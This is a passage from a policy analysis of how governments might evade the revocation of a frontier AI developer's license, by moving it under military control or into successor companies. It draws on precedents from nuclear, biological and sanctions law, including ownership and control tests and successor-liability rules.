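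Under an AI version of paragraph 14, Developer A's government would have to report that it had taken over the model and, say, 20,000 chips. It would promise not to use them for anything the treaty banned outright, and would return them to licensing when civilian use resumed. Even this modest clause would give the authority more information than the proposal for civilian AI, which contains no such duties for the systems it excludes.

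This arrangement would work better for chips than for model weights. Chips, like uranium, can't be in two places at once, and inspectors can measure uranium when it comes back, but a government could return a model to civilian use and keep a copy. The promise about banned uses is also harder to write for AI. A submarine reactor and a bomb are different objects, but a general-purpose model that plans supply routes may also be able to find flaws in another country's power grid.

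### Iran's AMAD Plan and its successors

Iran's nuclear weapons research shows how a program can change form under a defense ministry's control. It is not a case of revocation, because no outside body had licensed the work, the ministry ran it from the start, and Iran's own leaders ordered it to stop.

In a November annex, the IAEA (2011) traced the organizations involved. According to the agency's member states, covert work began in the late 1980s and came under the Physics Research Centre, which Iran opened in Tehran in 1989. Around 2000, the work passed to the AMAD Plan, whose executive officer was Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Ostensibly private companies bought goods for AMAD. One of them, Kimia Maadan, also helped with purchases for Iran's civilian nuclear organization, so its orders looked ordinary.

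In late 2003, senior officials ordered the program to halt. Staff stayed on to write up what their projects had achieved, and the program cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces to leave little that could identify the work. Iran also cleared the research center's old site completely and said it was returning the land to the municipality.

Member states told the agency that some activities later resumed under SADAT, a new section of the defense ministry. It had at least seven centers, which openly did conventional military research and used university laboratories and students. In mid-2008 Fakhrizadeh became head of Malek Ashtar University of Technology and merged the centers into it. In February 2011 he moved to a neighboring site, where he led the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research, known by its Farsi initials as SPND.

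Fakhrizadeh and the defense ministry remained involved throughout, but establishing this took an unusual amount of intelligence. In 2005 the agency learned of more than a thousand pages of documents, which one member state later helped it examine. More than ten states supplied material such as procurement, travel and financial records. The agency also used satellite images and interviews, including one with a leading member of the smuggling network that had supplied Iran. Its account came nine months after the move to SPND, but about eight years after the halt order. Even then, the agency acknowledged that it understood the period after 2003 much less well.

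The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) reports that Iran confirmed much of the agency's information about the organizations but denied that AMAD had existed as part of a weapons program. The agency concluded that Iran had a structure suitable for coordinating weapons-related work before the end of 2003, and that later activities "were not part of a coordinated effort." In a separate statement, the IAEA said it had no credible indications of such activities after 2009. An IAEA spokesperson (2018) restated the 2015 assessment on 1 May, the day after Israel announced that it had seized an Iranian archive on the program.

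The evidence that the leadership carried over is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the weapons work did. SPND appeared after the last credible sign of that work. It would count as a successor if an authority judged it by who ran it, but not if the authority required proof of renewed weapons research. Developer A's government could create the same difficulty by keeping the team together in a military institute and waiting a year before training any models.

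Later reporting describes SPND mainly as a store of people and knowledge. Giveh (2024) writes in *SPND Legal and Budget Analysis* that it inherited many AMAD staff and built on AMAD's groups for high explosives and neutron research. He dates its start to 2010, when a direct mandate from Iran's supreme leader bypassed the usual procedure for creating a government body. Parliament passed a law establishing SPND only in April 2024, so by his dating it operated for 14 years without a founding statute.

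The 2024 law exempts SPND from the national audit office and lets it found research institutes and companies and use the defense ministry's staff. The armed forces' General Staff chooses its research topics. SPND's published budget did not keep up with inflation that year. Giveh takes this as a sign that its money was moving out of public view, which is plausible but unproven. The Free Press, which translated the legislation, reported that SPND would develop nonconventional weapons without civilian oversight, although the text doesn't specifically mention a nuclear bomb.

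Ties to universities make it harder to tell where a military program ends. A defense ministry spokesman quoted by Giveh said the ministry had contracts with 100 universities and 1,200 technology firms. Critical Threats Project's *Dispersed but Not Degraded* (2015) had already cited the academic ties of Malek Ashtar University and SPND to argue that any nuclear deal needed to include Iran's universities in its verification. A military AI institute could use students and campus computing in the same way, so an inspection of its own building might miss much of the work.

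### Germany's General Staff after Versailles

No modern licensing proposal has a successor clause as broad as Article 160 of the Treaty of Versailles. Under it, Germany had to dissolve the Great General Staff, which planned its wars, and could not reconstitute it "in any form." In October 1919 the army opened the Truppenamt, or Troop Office, inside the defense ministry. Its first head, Hans von Seeckt, had been a senior General Staff officer. The office took over planning, organization, training and the study of foreign armies. Some of the staff's other functions went to civilian bodies. Its historians, for example, moved to a new national archive.

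Germany barely hid the Truppenamt. The treaty allowed it an army of 100,000, which needed people to plan its training and supplies, so the government could present the office as ordinary administration. The Allies had inspectors in Germany from 1920. In January 1925, after a general inspection and more than five years after the office opened, they formally accused Germany of rebuilding the General Staff in another form.

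The Allies cited this alleged violation, among others, as a reason to keep their troops in Cologne, which they had been due to leave that month. But relations improved during 1925, the troops left by early 1926, and the inspectors went home in January 1927. The Truppenamt kept operating, and in 1935 Germany openly renamed it the General Staff of the Army.

The phrase "in any form" extended the ban on the General Staff to renamed bodies, but it did not specify how much planning an army office could do before it counted as a General Staff. If a regime banned Developer A's return "in any form" but let the defense ministry keep an AI office, there would be the same dispute over how much AI work that office could do before it counted as Developer A's successor.

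### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union did the opposite and hid a military program in a civilian enterprise. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of biological weapons by soldiers and civilians alike. Within about two years it had founded Biopreparat, officially a civilian maker of vaccines and other medicines. The defense ministry funded its secret weapons research. Legitimate drug production gave Biopreparat a reason to own fermenters and handle dangerous microbes, and the convention had no inspectors to check for weapons work.

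Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes in Leningrad, exposed the Soviet biological weapons program when he defected to Britain in October 1989, some 15 years after the organization began. Western governments had suspected such a program since a 1979 anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992. Biopreparat's former deputy head, Ken Alibek, moved to the United States that year and later said the organization had employed tens of thousands of people.

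The Biopreparat case suggests that the choice between a military and a civilian institute depends on the rules. If the rules exclude military AI, a government has a reason to put Developer A under the army. If they cover both military and civilian AI but military sites are inspected more closely, a civilian medical AI institute may be the better cover.

### The defense university's aliases

China's National University of Defense Technology belongs to the armed forces, so it had no need to hide from its own government and needed its alias only to buy from abroad. The US Commerce Department exposed the alias in 2019 but did not publish the evidence linking it to the university.

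The alias shows that a military institute may still need foreign suppliers, and that an openly military name makes buying from them difficult. An alias can also become less useful if the institute develops its own replacements for foreign parts. In 2015, the United States restricted sales of American processors for the university's Tianhe-2 supercomputer. The university then designed its own accelerator, which the upgraded machine was using by 2018.

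### What the state would give up

Suppose Developer A earned $2 billion a year from its customers and that 300 of its 1,500 staff were foreign nationals. Under military control, that revenue would stop and the government would have to pay the running costs. Most of the foreign nationals would probably fail to get security clearance, and some of the other 1,200 staff would leave because they could no longer publish or talk about their work.

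Losing users would also hurt the model. Developers learn from how customers use their products and from the failures customers report, and soldiers and intelligence analysts are a much smaller group with narrower needs. Foreign cloud companies and chipmakers might also stop selling to the institute, because their own governments restrict sales to military users or because they don't want the publicity.

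Private owners hold 60 percent of Developer A, which is a further problem. If the government seized the company, it would have to compensate them or frighten investors away from its other AI firms. It could avoid some of this by hiring the staff, copying the weights and leaving the owners with an empty company, but they would still lose their money and might sue.

None of the historical programs is a good guide to how long a state would bear these costs. SPND is small, even allowing for money outside its published budget. Giveh puts its public funding at less than one percent of Iran's defense budget. A frontier developer needs expensive chips and electricity every year, and private investors have paid for most of this. In the 2022 figures that Trager and colleagues cite, American firms spent almost 16 times as much on AI as the US government. These figures are old, but they suggest how much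 private money a government might have to replace.

An open transfer would also show other governments that the state wants frontier AI for military use and is willing to defy a revocation to get it. They could respond by restricting its access to chips or by expanding their own military programs. The people involved may be in more danger too. Assassins killed Fakhrizadeh in late 2020, and Israeli air attacks killed Iran's defense minister in February 2026 (Lamson 2026, *Iran’s New Defense Minister Brings Extensive Missile Experience and Ambitious Plans*). Those killings were part of a much wider conflict, and an AI institute elsewhere would not necessarily face anything similar.

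A government can reduce the downsides of such a move. Another licensed developer in the same country could take over Developer A's customers, which would keep much of the revenue at home. The institute might need only the few hundred people who train the model, leaving salespeople and support staff to find other jobs. Secrecy would weaken the signal, although thousands of customers would notice that the product had disappeared.

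These drawbacks would probably deter a government that mainly wanted a successful AI industry. They would do much less to deter one that expected a war or thought a rival was about to gain a decisive lead. Revocation is most likely to lead to a developer being moved into the military when a government has these fears, which is also when the model is most dangerous.

### Whether covering military work would close the gap

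A regime could require a license for all frontier training, whoever does it. Moving Developer A into a military institute would then change nothing legally, because the institute would need its own license. This would remove the worst feature of licensing only civilian developers, which is that a government can end its obligations by decree.

However, Versailles and the Biological Weapons Convention both covered military work, and neither stopped it. The Allies had inspectors and found the Truppenamt, but lost interest in acting on what they knew. The parties to the convention had no inspectors and depended on a defector to learn of the violation. In both cases the ban gave other countries legal grounds to respond, but they still had to find the violation and be willing to act.

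The technical side may be more manageable. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) assumes that governments are heavily involved in AI projects and that well-resourced states will try to cheat. It proposes tracking AI chips through their narrow supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centers. A chip count doesn't depend on whether the operator is a company or an army. The paper also favors whistleblower programs and interviews, an approach that Pasechnik's defection strongly supports. Most of the methods it describes need years of development, but physical inspections could start immediately if the defense ministry let inspectors in.

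Defense ministries have reasons to refuse inspection. An inspector would learn what a military model could and couldn't do, and a rival would value both. Trager and colleagues worry that states might use a monitoring organization to get at the technology of civilian laboratories, and that fear would be stronger for military ones. Governments are also reluctant to give up a military option before they know what it is worth. In the nuclear case, they accepted a ban on bombs but kept the right to build submarine reactors.

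States have sometimes allowed inspections of their military sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors verified the destruction of every declared military stockpile, finishing in 2023. The United States and Russia also inspected each other's nuclear bases for years. But inspectors could count warheads and shells, and the states that owned the chemical weapons had agreed to destroy them. Armed forces want more AI, and no treaty has required them to give it up.

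Even a government that has agreed to give inspectors access can end it quickly. In July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, which parliament had passed the week before with 221 of the 223 members present in favor, according to JURIST's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025). A government that had decided to keep Developer A working could pass a similar law suspending cooperation with AI inspectors.

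Full coverage therefore seems right in principle but unlikely in the near term. States might more easily agree to a narrower rule that keeps an exemption for military AI but denies it to any program that took staff, weights or chips from a developer after an investigation of that developer began. Existing military programs could continue, and the state would have to report the transfers, much as paragraph 14 requires for nuclear material. A government that expected an investigation could still avoid the rule by opening a small military institute years in advance and lending it a few dozen of Developer A's engineers before the investigation began.

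## Extending a revocation through ownership and control

A government that doesn't want to put Developer A under the army needs a civilian body to run the program, usually a company. Because companies have owners and managers, an authority could extend a revocation to any company connected with the revoked one. It could define the connection by shareholding (an ownership test) or by the power to direct a company regardless of shareholding (a control test).

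A newly founded company would have no license to revoke, but the authority would need the tests as grounds for refusing it one. The tests would also matter if an affiliate already held a license, because a licensed subsidiary of Developer A could lawfully take over the work on the day of the revocation unless the revocation covered the subsidiary too. Chipmakers and cloud companies would also need a rule for deciding which customers to turn away.

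### How the ownership test works

The usual model is the US Treasury's 50 percent rule. The Treasury keeps a list of sanctioned people and companies whose property Americans must freeze. Americans must also freeze the property of an unlisted company if listed parties own at least half of it. Under the Treasury's guidance of August 2014, the stakes of several listed owners count together.

The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 applied the same threshold to the Commerce Department's Entity List. Before that, as WilmerHale's *Beware of Affiliates* explains, the list's restrictions covered a listed company's branch even if it traded under another name, but not a legally distinct subsidiary. The Bureau of Industry and Security was concerned that listed companies could evade the restrictions by founding new foreign companies, and that it had to keep publishing rules to add those companies by name,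 whereas coverage under the Affiliates Rule would be automatic.

Suppose a licensing authority copied this test and made Developer A the restricted party. If A owns 60 percent of company B, the revocation covers B. If B in turn owns 50 percent of company C, it covers C as well. A's economic share of C is only 30 percent:

0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30

That figure doesn't affect the result, because once A owns at least half of B, the test treats B as fully restricted and counts B's stake in C in full. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025) calls this a "light switch" principle. If A owned exactly half of the first company in a chain of five, and each company owned exactly half of the next, the restriction would reach the fifth even though A's economic share of it would be about 3 percent.

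The bureau adds together the stakes held by different restricted owners. In its example, one listed company owns 35 percent of a third company and another owns 15 percent, so the restrictions apply to the third company and to any foreign company it half-owns. If Developer A held 35 percent of a new laboratory and another developer with a revoked license held 15 percent, the same rule would cover the laboratory, even though each held only a minority stake.

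The Treasury's guidance includes a case that shows the weakness of the light switch. A sanctioned person owns 25 percent of each of two companies, and those two companies each own half of a third. The person's economic share of the third company is 25 percent:

(0.25 × 0.50) + (0.25 × 0.50) = 0.25

The rule does not cover the third company, because neither of the companies in between reached the threshold. If the same person owned half of one company, which owned half of another, their economic share in the second would again be 25 percent, but the rule would cover both. A developer could therefore keep a large indirect interest in a successor by spreading it across several companies and staying below half in each.

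A company's owners may also face different restrictions. Cleary Gottlieb describes a company owned 45 percent by a listed military end user and 10 percent by an Entity List company. Together they pass the threshold, so the company faces the strictest terms that apply to either owner, even if those come from the 10 percent holder. An AI authority would need a similar rule. If one owner had lost only its license to deploy models and another had also lost its license to train them, applying the stricter revocation would stop their joint company from training models for the second owner.

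The test is simple but can be laborious to apply. Under the Affiliates Rule, exporters had to find out who owned their foreign customers, and they were liable for an unlawful sale even if they had made an honest mistake. An exporter that knew a listed party owned part of a customer, but not how much, had to determine the share, obtain a license or find an applicable exemption before selling. A licensing authority would be in a better position than an exporter because it could require an applicant to document all its owners and withhold the license until the applicant did so.

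### What the ownership test leaves out

The test does not cover a 49 percent stake. Developer A could sell 11 percent of company B to a friendly investor, keep the right to choose the directors, and have B continue its work. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* reports that the bureau confirmed this result for companies that listed parties control without owning half. Shared directors or a large minority stake do not automatically trigger the restriction, but exporters should treat them as warning signs and investigate further. The bureau can still add such a company to the list by name, though this involves delays.

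The Treasury has sometimes required more than a stake below half. In January 2019 it lifted sanctions on En+, a Russian energy and metals group, after the sanctioned businessman Oleg Deripaska cut his stake from about 70 percent to just under 45 percent. The Treasury also required limits on his voting rights, a majority-independent board, and regular audits. These conditions amounted to a control test for one company. The Treasury could impose them because En+ needed its permission to return to normal business, just as a successor company would need a regulator's permission to obtain an AI license.

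The Affiliates Rule also excludes American companies such as Aivres, no matter how much of them a listed party owns. The Entity List contains only foreign parties, and the rule kept that limit. An international regime that licensed developers everywhere would not need this exception.

The most serious gap for state-backed developers is that the ownership test runs in only one direction. Thompson Hine's *BIS Expands Entity List End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) reports the bureau's guidance that restrictions pass down from a listed company to the companies it owns, but not up to its owners. If the state fund that owns 40 percent of Developer A founds company D and keeps all the shares, the test does not cover D, because A owns none of it. The result would be the same if the fund owned all of Developer A, because the restriction could not pass up to the fund and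 then down to D.

American law has a second rule that bears on this gap, but it fits a successor poorly. In its *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated November 2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that an unlisted company probably breaks the law if it acts as an agent, front or shell for a listed one. That would cover a company that bought chips and passed them to Developer A. But D would be using the chips itself, working for a state fund that nobody had restricted, and A might no longer be doing anything.

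The bureau's denial orders, which take away a party's right to participate in American exports, are a closer parallel to revocation. The Affiliates Rule does not apply to them because they have their own procedure for related persons, who receive notice and a chance to respond. That procedure covers people and companies related by ownership, control, affiliation or other business connections, so it could extend further than a 50 percent threshold. However, officials have to make the case against each company separately, which would bring back much of the delay that an automatic test avoids.

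### The suspensions of the Affiliates Rule

The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and was in force for six weeks before it was suspended. In October, China broadened its export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in many electronic and military products. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of that month and agreed to a trade truce, under which China suspended its new controls and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule. Bloomberg's *US Formally Delays Affiliates Rule for One Year in US-China Pact* (2025) described the rule's suspension as one of the Trump administration's key concessions.

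The bureau suspended the rule with one short notice, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). It could act at once because American law exempts this kind of export regulation from the usual requirements for advance notice and public comment. The suspension began on 10 November 2025, and the rule was scheduled to return automatically a year later. The bureau estimated that exporters would submit 245 fewer license applications during that year. That is a small number for such a broad rule, but it excludes sales that exporters would have abandoned without applying.

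The rule did not return on schedule. According to the National Law Review, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in September 2026 that the truce would last two more months, and on 9 November the bureau extended the suspension to match, until 10 January 2027. China announced a two-month extension of its own waivers the same day, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that the bureau gave no substantive reason for the delay and had still not considered the public's comments on the original rule. The firm also advises that exporters must keep checking their customers' owners in the meantime. That is prudent, but the 2025 notice suspended every change the rule had made, including the specific duty to resolve uncertain ownership.

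By late November, negotiators were discussing a further extension of the truce, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China had just extended its pause on a separate mineral export ban until 27 January, and Washington had announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) adds that Beijing had threatened countermeasures over new American limits on China's access to AI chips in overseas data centers. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December. The rule will return on 10 January unless the bureau acts again, but the National Law Review expects it to remain a negotiating tool either way.

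Officials in Washington could have given up the rule without thinking it was a mistake, simply because they wanted rare earths more. That may have been a reasonable choice, since American manufacturers depended on them. But the bureau also paused new Entity List entries for most of the same period, so it was neither covering affiliates automatically nor naming them one at a time. The Treasury's 50 percent rule applied throughout, so the concession did not reflect a general loss of faith in ownership tests.

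A state backing a revoked developer would have a strong reason to ask for a similar concession, and it might control something other governments need, such as minerals, energy or chip production. Writing the ownership test into a treaty would help, because a single government could not then suspend it by publishing a notice. But the parties could still amend the treaty or quietly stop enforcing the test, and a powerful state could probably persuade some of them to do so.

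### The control test in Europe and Britain

The European Union and the United Kingdom add a control test to their ownership tests. EU guidance lists signs of control, including the power to appoint most of a company's board, the right to use its assets, and dominant influence over it without a formal right. If a sanctioned person controls a company that is not itself sanctioned, paying the company generally counts as paying the person. The payer can rebut this by showing that the money would not benefit the sanctioned person.

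The UK's sanctions regulations on Russia treat a company as sanctioned if a sanctioned person holds more than half of its shares or votes, or can appoint or remove most of its board. A stake of exactly 50 percent is therefore not enough by itself, although it would be for the US Treasury. British guidance does not automatically combine the stakes of separate sanctioned owners unless they have an arrangement to act together or one controls the other's rights. An alternative condition can still cover such companies, regardless of shareholding, if one could reasonably expect the sanctioned person to be able, if they chose, to get the company's affairs run as they wished in most cases or in significant respects, by whatever means.

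Extending the revocation to companies that Developer A controls would cover company B even if A held only 49 percent of its shares, provided A kept the right to choose B's directors. It could also cover a company in which A had no shares but whose managers still took instructions from A's chief executive, if the authority had evidence of those instructions.

Company D remains a problem because the state fund, not Developer A, owns and controls it. Developer A may by then have no managers left to control any company. To extend the revocation to D, the authority would have to make the fund or the state itself a restricted party, or adopt a rule about companies that share a controller. Both options raise the question of how much of an economy a government controls.

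### Whether President Putin controls Russian companies

Britain sanctioned President Vladimir Putin in February 2022. Defendants in English lawsuits soon argued that he controlled the Russian companies suing them, and that sanctions therefore prevented the courts from helping those companies.

In *Mints v PJSC National Bank Trust*, two Russian banks had sued the businessman Boris Mints and others over an alleged fraud. One of the banks, National Bank Trust, was not on the British sanctions list, but Russia's central bank owned almost all of it. Britain had sanctioned Putin and the central bank's governor, Elvira Nabiullina. The High Court ruled in January 2023 that the control test did not cover influence from holding political office.

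The Court of Appeal disagreed that October. It read "by whatever means" to include political power, and considered that National Bank Trust was under the control of a sanctioned official. The court recognized that on this reading Putin might control every company in Russia. It said that if this was absurd, the government and Parliament should change the wording. Its view of control did not decide the case, because the court had already held that sanctions did not stop English judges from ruling on the banks' claims. Later judges were therefore not strictly bound by that view.

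A High Court judge took a narrower approach the next month, in *Litasco v Der Mond Oil*. Litasco, a Swiss trading company owned by the Russian oil producer Lukoil, was suing a customer over unpaid debts. The judge accepted that Putin could probably bring Litasco under his control if he decided to, but read the regulations as covering only influence that a person already had over a company's affairs. He found no evidence that Putin was directing Litasco's business, and distinguished *Mints* because National Bank Trust belonged to an organ of the state.

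The British government took a similar position. In guidance published in November 2023, the Foreign Office and the Treasury said that Putin did not control every entity in the Russian economy merely by being president, and that a claim that he controlled a private company needed sufficient evidence in each case. They said that the government did not generally regard sanctioned officials as controlling the public bodies they led, and that it would try to sanction a body by name if it thought an official did control it. In *Hellard v OJSC Rossiysky Kredit Bank* (2024), a case about Russian banks in liquidation, the High Court accepted that control could be legal or practical, and present or potential, but did not find enough evidence that Putin controlled the banks.

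The later rulings and the guidance make the test workable for ordinary trade, since a British firm could not practically treat every Russian customer as controlled by Putin. They would be less useful against a successor to Developer A. At first, a new laboratory might need no instructions from the government, because its managers would already know what the state wanted and would depend on its money. If an authority had to prove that the state was directing the laboratory, it could spend months looking for instructions that were never given.

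### EDF and CGN

A similar problem arose in EU competition law over Hinkley Point, a nuclear power project in England. The French company EDF and China General Nuclear Power Corporation (CGN) planned to control it and two related projects jointly. The European Commission reviews mergers only if the companies involved have enough turnover. CGN's own EU turnover was too low, so in March 2016 the Commission had to decide whether to add the turnover of other Chinese state companies to it.

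The Chinese state owned CGN through a body called Central SASAC, which holds and supervises the central government's stakes in large companies. Under EU merger rules, a state-owned company counts as separate from the state's other companies if it has an independent power of decision. In some earlier cases involving Chinese state companies, such as *Bluestar/Elkem* (2011), the Commission had left the question of independence open because the answer would not have changed the result.

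In *EDF/CGN*, the Commission found that Central SASAC could influence CGN's strategic investment decisions and could get state companies to coordinate, at least in the energy industry. It therefore combined the turnover of Central SASAC's energy companies, which brought the deal under EU review. It approved the deal without conditions.

The decision shows one way an authority can treat state-owned companies as a group without including the state's whole economy. The Commission grouped companies in one industry under one state shareholder, so it did not have to decide whether the Chinese government controlled every bank and airline. It relied on SASAC's ability to coordinate the companies and did not need to find a specific order behind this investment. By the same reasoning, Developer A and company D would belong to one group if the state fund could coordinate the AI companies it owned.

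But the stakes were much lower than they would be after a revocation. Being part of a group meant that EDF and CGN had to notify the Commission and wait for its approval. If the Commission had grouped the companies wrongly, the main harm would have been some paperwork and delay. Wrongly grouping AI developers after a revocation could shut down a laboratory that had broken no rules. Evidence of the kind the Commission relied on may be enough to require an inspection or a new application, but it seems too weak to justify a ban by itself.

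### How wide a test to use

The table applies three possible tests to companies connected to Developer A. Under the common-control test, a revocation covers any company that the same owner or controller actually directs. Under the potential-control test, which follows the broader reading in *Mints*, a revocation covers any company that the state could direct if it chose.

| Company | Ownership test | Common-control test | Potential-control test |
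|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary in which A owns 60 percent | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Company in which A owns 49 percent and appoints the board | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| New laboratory wholly owned by the state fund | Not covered | Covered if the fund also directs A | Covered |
| Hospital chain wholly owned by the state fund | Not covered | Covered if the fund also directs A | Covered |
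| Private laboratory founded by A's former staff, with government contracts | Not covered | Covered only with evidence of direction | Covered |
| Rival private AI developer in the same country | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered |

The ownership test does not cover the state fund's new laboratory, which is the most obvious successor. The potential control test covers it, but also covers a rival developer that may have had nothing to do with the violation. The common control test comes closest to the right result, but it depends on whether the fund's 40 percent stake lets it direct Developer A. The fund probably can if thousands of small investors own the other 60 percent. If one family owns that 60 percent, the fund may have little influence over Developer A, and the revocation would not extend to its new laboratory.

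Extending a revocation to the hospital chain is less serious than extending sanctions to it. Sanctions freeze property or cut off supplies, so applying them to a hospital by mistake could harm patients. Revoking an AI license stops only frontier AI work, which the hospitals weren't doing. The burden of a broad test would fall almost entirely on the country's other AI developers and their customers.

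That harm could still be large. If a country had five licensed developers and the authority treated the other four as Developer A's affiliates, one company's violation would close the country's whole frontier industry. The other four would lose much of their reason to obey the rules, since obedience would not protect them. The state would probably, and rightly, regard this as a penalty against itself. An authority that wanted that result could bind the state openly without stretching the meaning of control.

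As a reasonable compromise, the authority could presume that a laboratory is a successor if it shares a controller with a revoked developer and began frontier work, or greatly expanded it, after the investigation started. The laboratory could rebut this by showing who chose its managers, who paid for its computing power and where its model came from. EU sanctions law places a similar burden on someone who wants to pay a company that a sanctioned person controls. Existing rivals would keep their licenses, and the authority would not need a written order from the government. The private laboratory founded by A's former staff might share no controller with A, so identifying it would require other tests based on staff and assets.

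### Affiliates in American state laws

American state laws on frontier AI already take affiliates into account, but only to decide which developers have the heavier duties. California's SB 53 applies its strictest requirements to a developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or through others. New York's amended RAISE Act takes much the same approach, and Illinois' SB 315 appears to do so too.

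These definitions cover owners and sister companies as well as subsidiaries, so they are broader than the Affiliates Rule in that respect. If the state fund controlled both Developer A and company D, A's $2 billion in revenue would count toward D's total, and D would have the duties of a large developer from its first day.

The effect might not last, because the laws use the previous year's revenue and a revoked developer soon stops earning much. If Developer A lost its license on 1 January, its income from the year before would keep D above $500 million for that year. In the second year, D's total would depend on its own sales and those of the fund's other companies. A laboratory funded by government grants or new capital might report little revenue of its own, so it could drop below the threshold while training a more capable model.

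California's definition of an affiliate also leaves "control" undefined, so a regulator and a developer could disagree about whether a 40 percent stake is enough. A second dispute could arise over governments, because American courts often presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include them. If a court applied that presumption, a foreign ministry that directed two laboratories might not count as their common controller.

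If a company founded by former employees, as Nettrix was, shared no owner or controller with their old firm, the old firm would not count as its affiliate. Another successor might copy Developer A's finished weights and only run the model. California defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, so this company might not be a frontier developer, whoever owned it.

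A state could close part of the gap by applying the heavier duties to anyone who trains or runs a sufficiently large model. SB 53 already defines a frontier model by whether the computing power used to train it exceeds 10²⁶ operations. The amount used to train a model does not change when the model passes to a new company, so a regulator would not have to establish who controlled the company before applying the duties.

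## Recognizing a successor that has no ownership link

Suppose Developer A's chief scientist founds company E on 2 January with money from private investors. Within a month, 400 of A's 1,500 staff have joined E, including most of those who trained A's model, and E has rented one of A's two data centers. Neither A nor the state fund owns shares in E or appoints its directors. An ownership test would not cover E, and a control test would cover it only if the authority could show that someone at A or in the government was directing it.

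A continuity test could treat E as A's successor based on what carried over from A, such as staff, assets or purpose. Nettrix, the server maker that former Sugon employees founded, would probably have met such a test when it opened. But some of A's staff would leave after a revocation even if nobody was planning a successor.

### Firms founded after a debarment

US government purchasing rules include a short test for whether a new firm continues a debarred one. Debarment bars a contractor from new government contracts for a set period, often because of fraud or serious failures in earlier work. *9.403 Definitions* (2026), part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), treats two firms as affiliates if either can control the other, or if a third party can control both. Signs of control include shared managers, family ties, shared premises and common use of employees. Another sign is a business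 founded after a contractor's debarment with "the same or similar management, ownership, or principal employees" as the debarred contractor.

Because of the "or" in that phrase, company E's chief scientist and training team would be enough to raise the question, even with new owners. The definition also covers firms founded after an agency has only proposed a debarment, so a contractor can't avoid it by founding a new one before the final decision. An AI authority would want the same rule, since Developer A might also have warning of a revocation.

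The regulation does not specify how many employees must carry over or how senior a "principal" employee must be. Under the regulation, these facts are also only signs of control, so E could answer that nobody at A can direct it. Debarment doesn't extend to affiliates automatically either. According to ConstructionRisk, a construction law website, the agency must name the affiliate, notify it in writing and let it respond. That takes time, but a new AI developer would have to wait for its license anyway.

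### When a buyer answers for the seller

Under American company law, a company that buys another's assets generally does not take on the seller's liabilities. *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012), a study of trucking and bus companies by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists four exceptions that most states recognize. The buyer is liable if it agreed to take on the seller's liabilities, if the deal amounted to a merger (a "de facto merger"), if the buyer is a "mere continuation" of the seller, or if the parties made the deal fraudulently to escape liability.

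Company E could probably avoid all four. It never agreed to take on the old company's liabilities. In most states, a mere continuation requires the same officers, directors and stockholders, and courts usually look for continuing shareholders in a de facto merger too, but E has new investors. Fraud does not depend on who owns the shares, but the authority would have to prove what the people involved intended, and there is an obvious innocent explanation for 400 employees changing jobs after their employer lost its license.

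Federal courts developed a broader test, called substantial continuity, with eight factors: whether the new company has the same employees, supervisors, production facilities, products, name, assets and general business operations as the old one, and whether it presents itself as a continuation of it. Officials told GAO that a case doesn't need all eight and that each counts equally. E would match on employees, supervisors, facilities, products and operations. It would differ in its name and how it presents itself, the two factors that are easiest to change. It would also match on assets if it took A's weights and code.

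Equal weighting makes little sense for an AI developer, whose training team matters far more than its name. Several federal appeals courts have refused to use the test in pollution cases because it makes buyers pay for harm that ordinary company law would leave with the seller. That objection is weaker for licensing, since refusing E a license would not make E pay A's debts, although E's investors could still lose their money.

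Which test applies can matter as much as what it requires. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates interstate trucks and buses, had to gather evidence for both federal and state tests after a 2010 ruling left it unclear which applied. Officials in its southern region told GAO that some cases that had taken three to six weeks now took six to twelve months.

State tests for succession varied widely. In Texas, a buyer was liable only if it had expressly accepted the liability. In New York, succession was hard to prove if the old and new companies had operated at the same time, even briefly. In Florida, a carrier could make succession hard to prove by naming a spouse as the new company's officer. FMCSA officials suspected that some carriers chose where to incorporate because of these differences. If a treaty left succession to each country's company law, Developer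 A could also choose where to incorporate, and its own government could rewrite the law to suit the developer.

### Microsoft and Inflection

There is already a finding under British merger law about an AI team that moved without a sale of shares. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, the American developer of the chatbot Pi, including its founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Inflection kept its products and granted Microsoft a non-exclusive license to its intellectual property. Microsoft also paid for a waiver of any legal claims over the hiring.

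The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's merger regulator, had to decide whether Microsoft had acquired an "enterprise," which British law defines as all or part of the activities of a business. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) distinguishes an enterprise from "bare assets," which a company could get by hiring people and buying equipment separately on the open market. The main question was whether the staff and assets together gave Microsoft some economic continuity with Inflection's earlier business.

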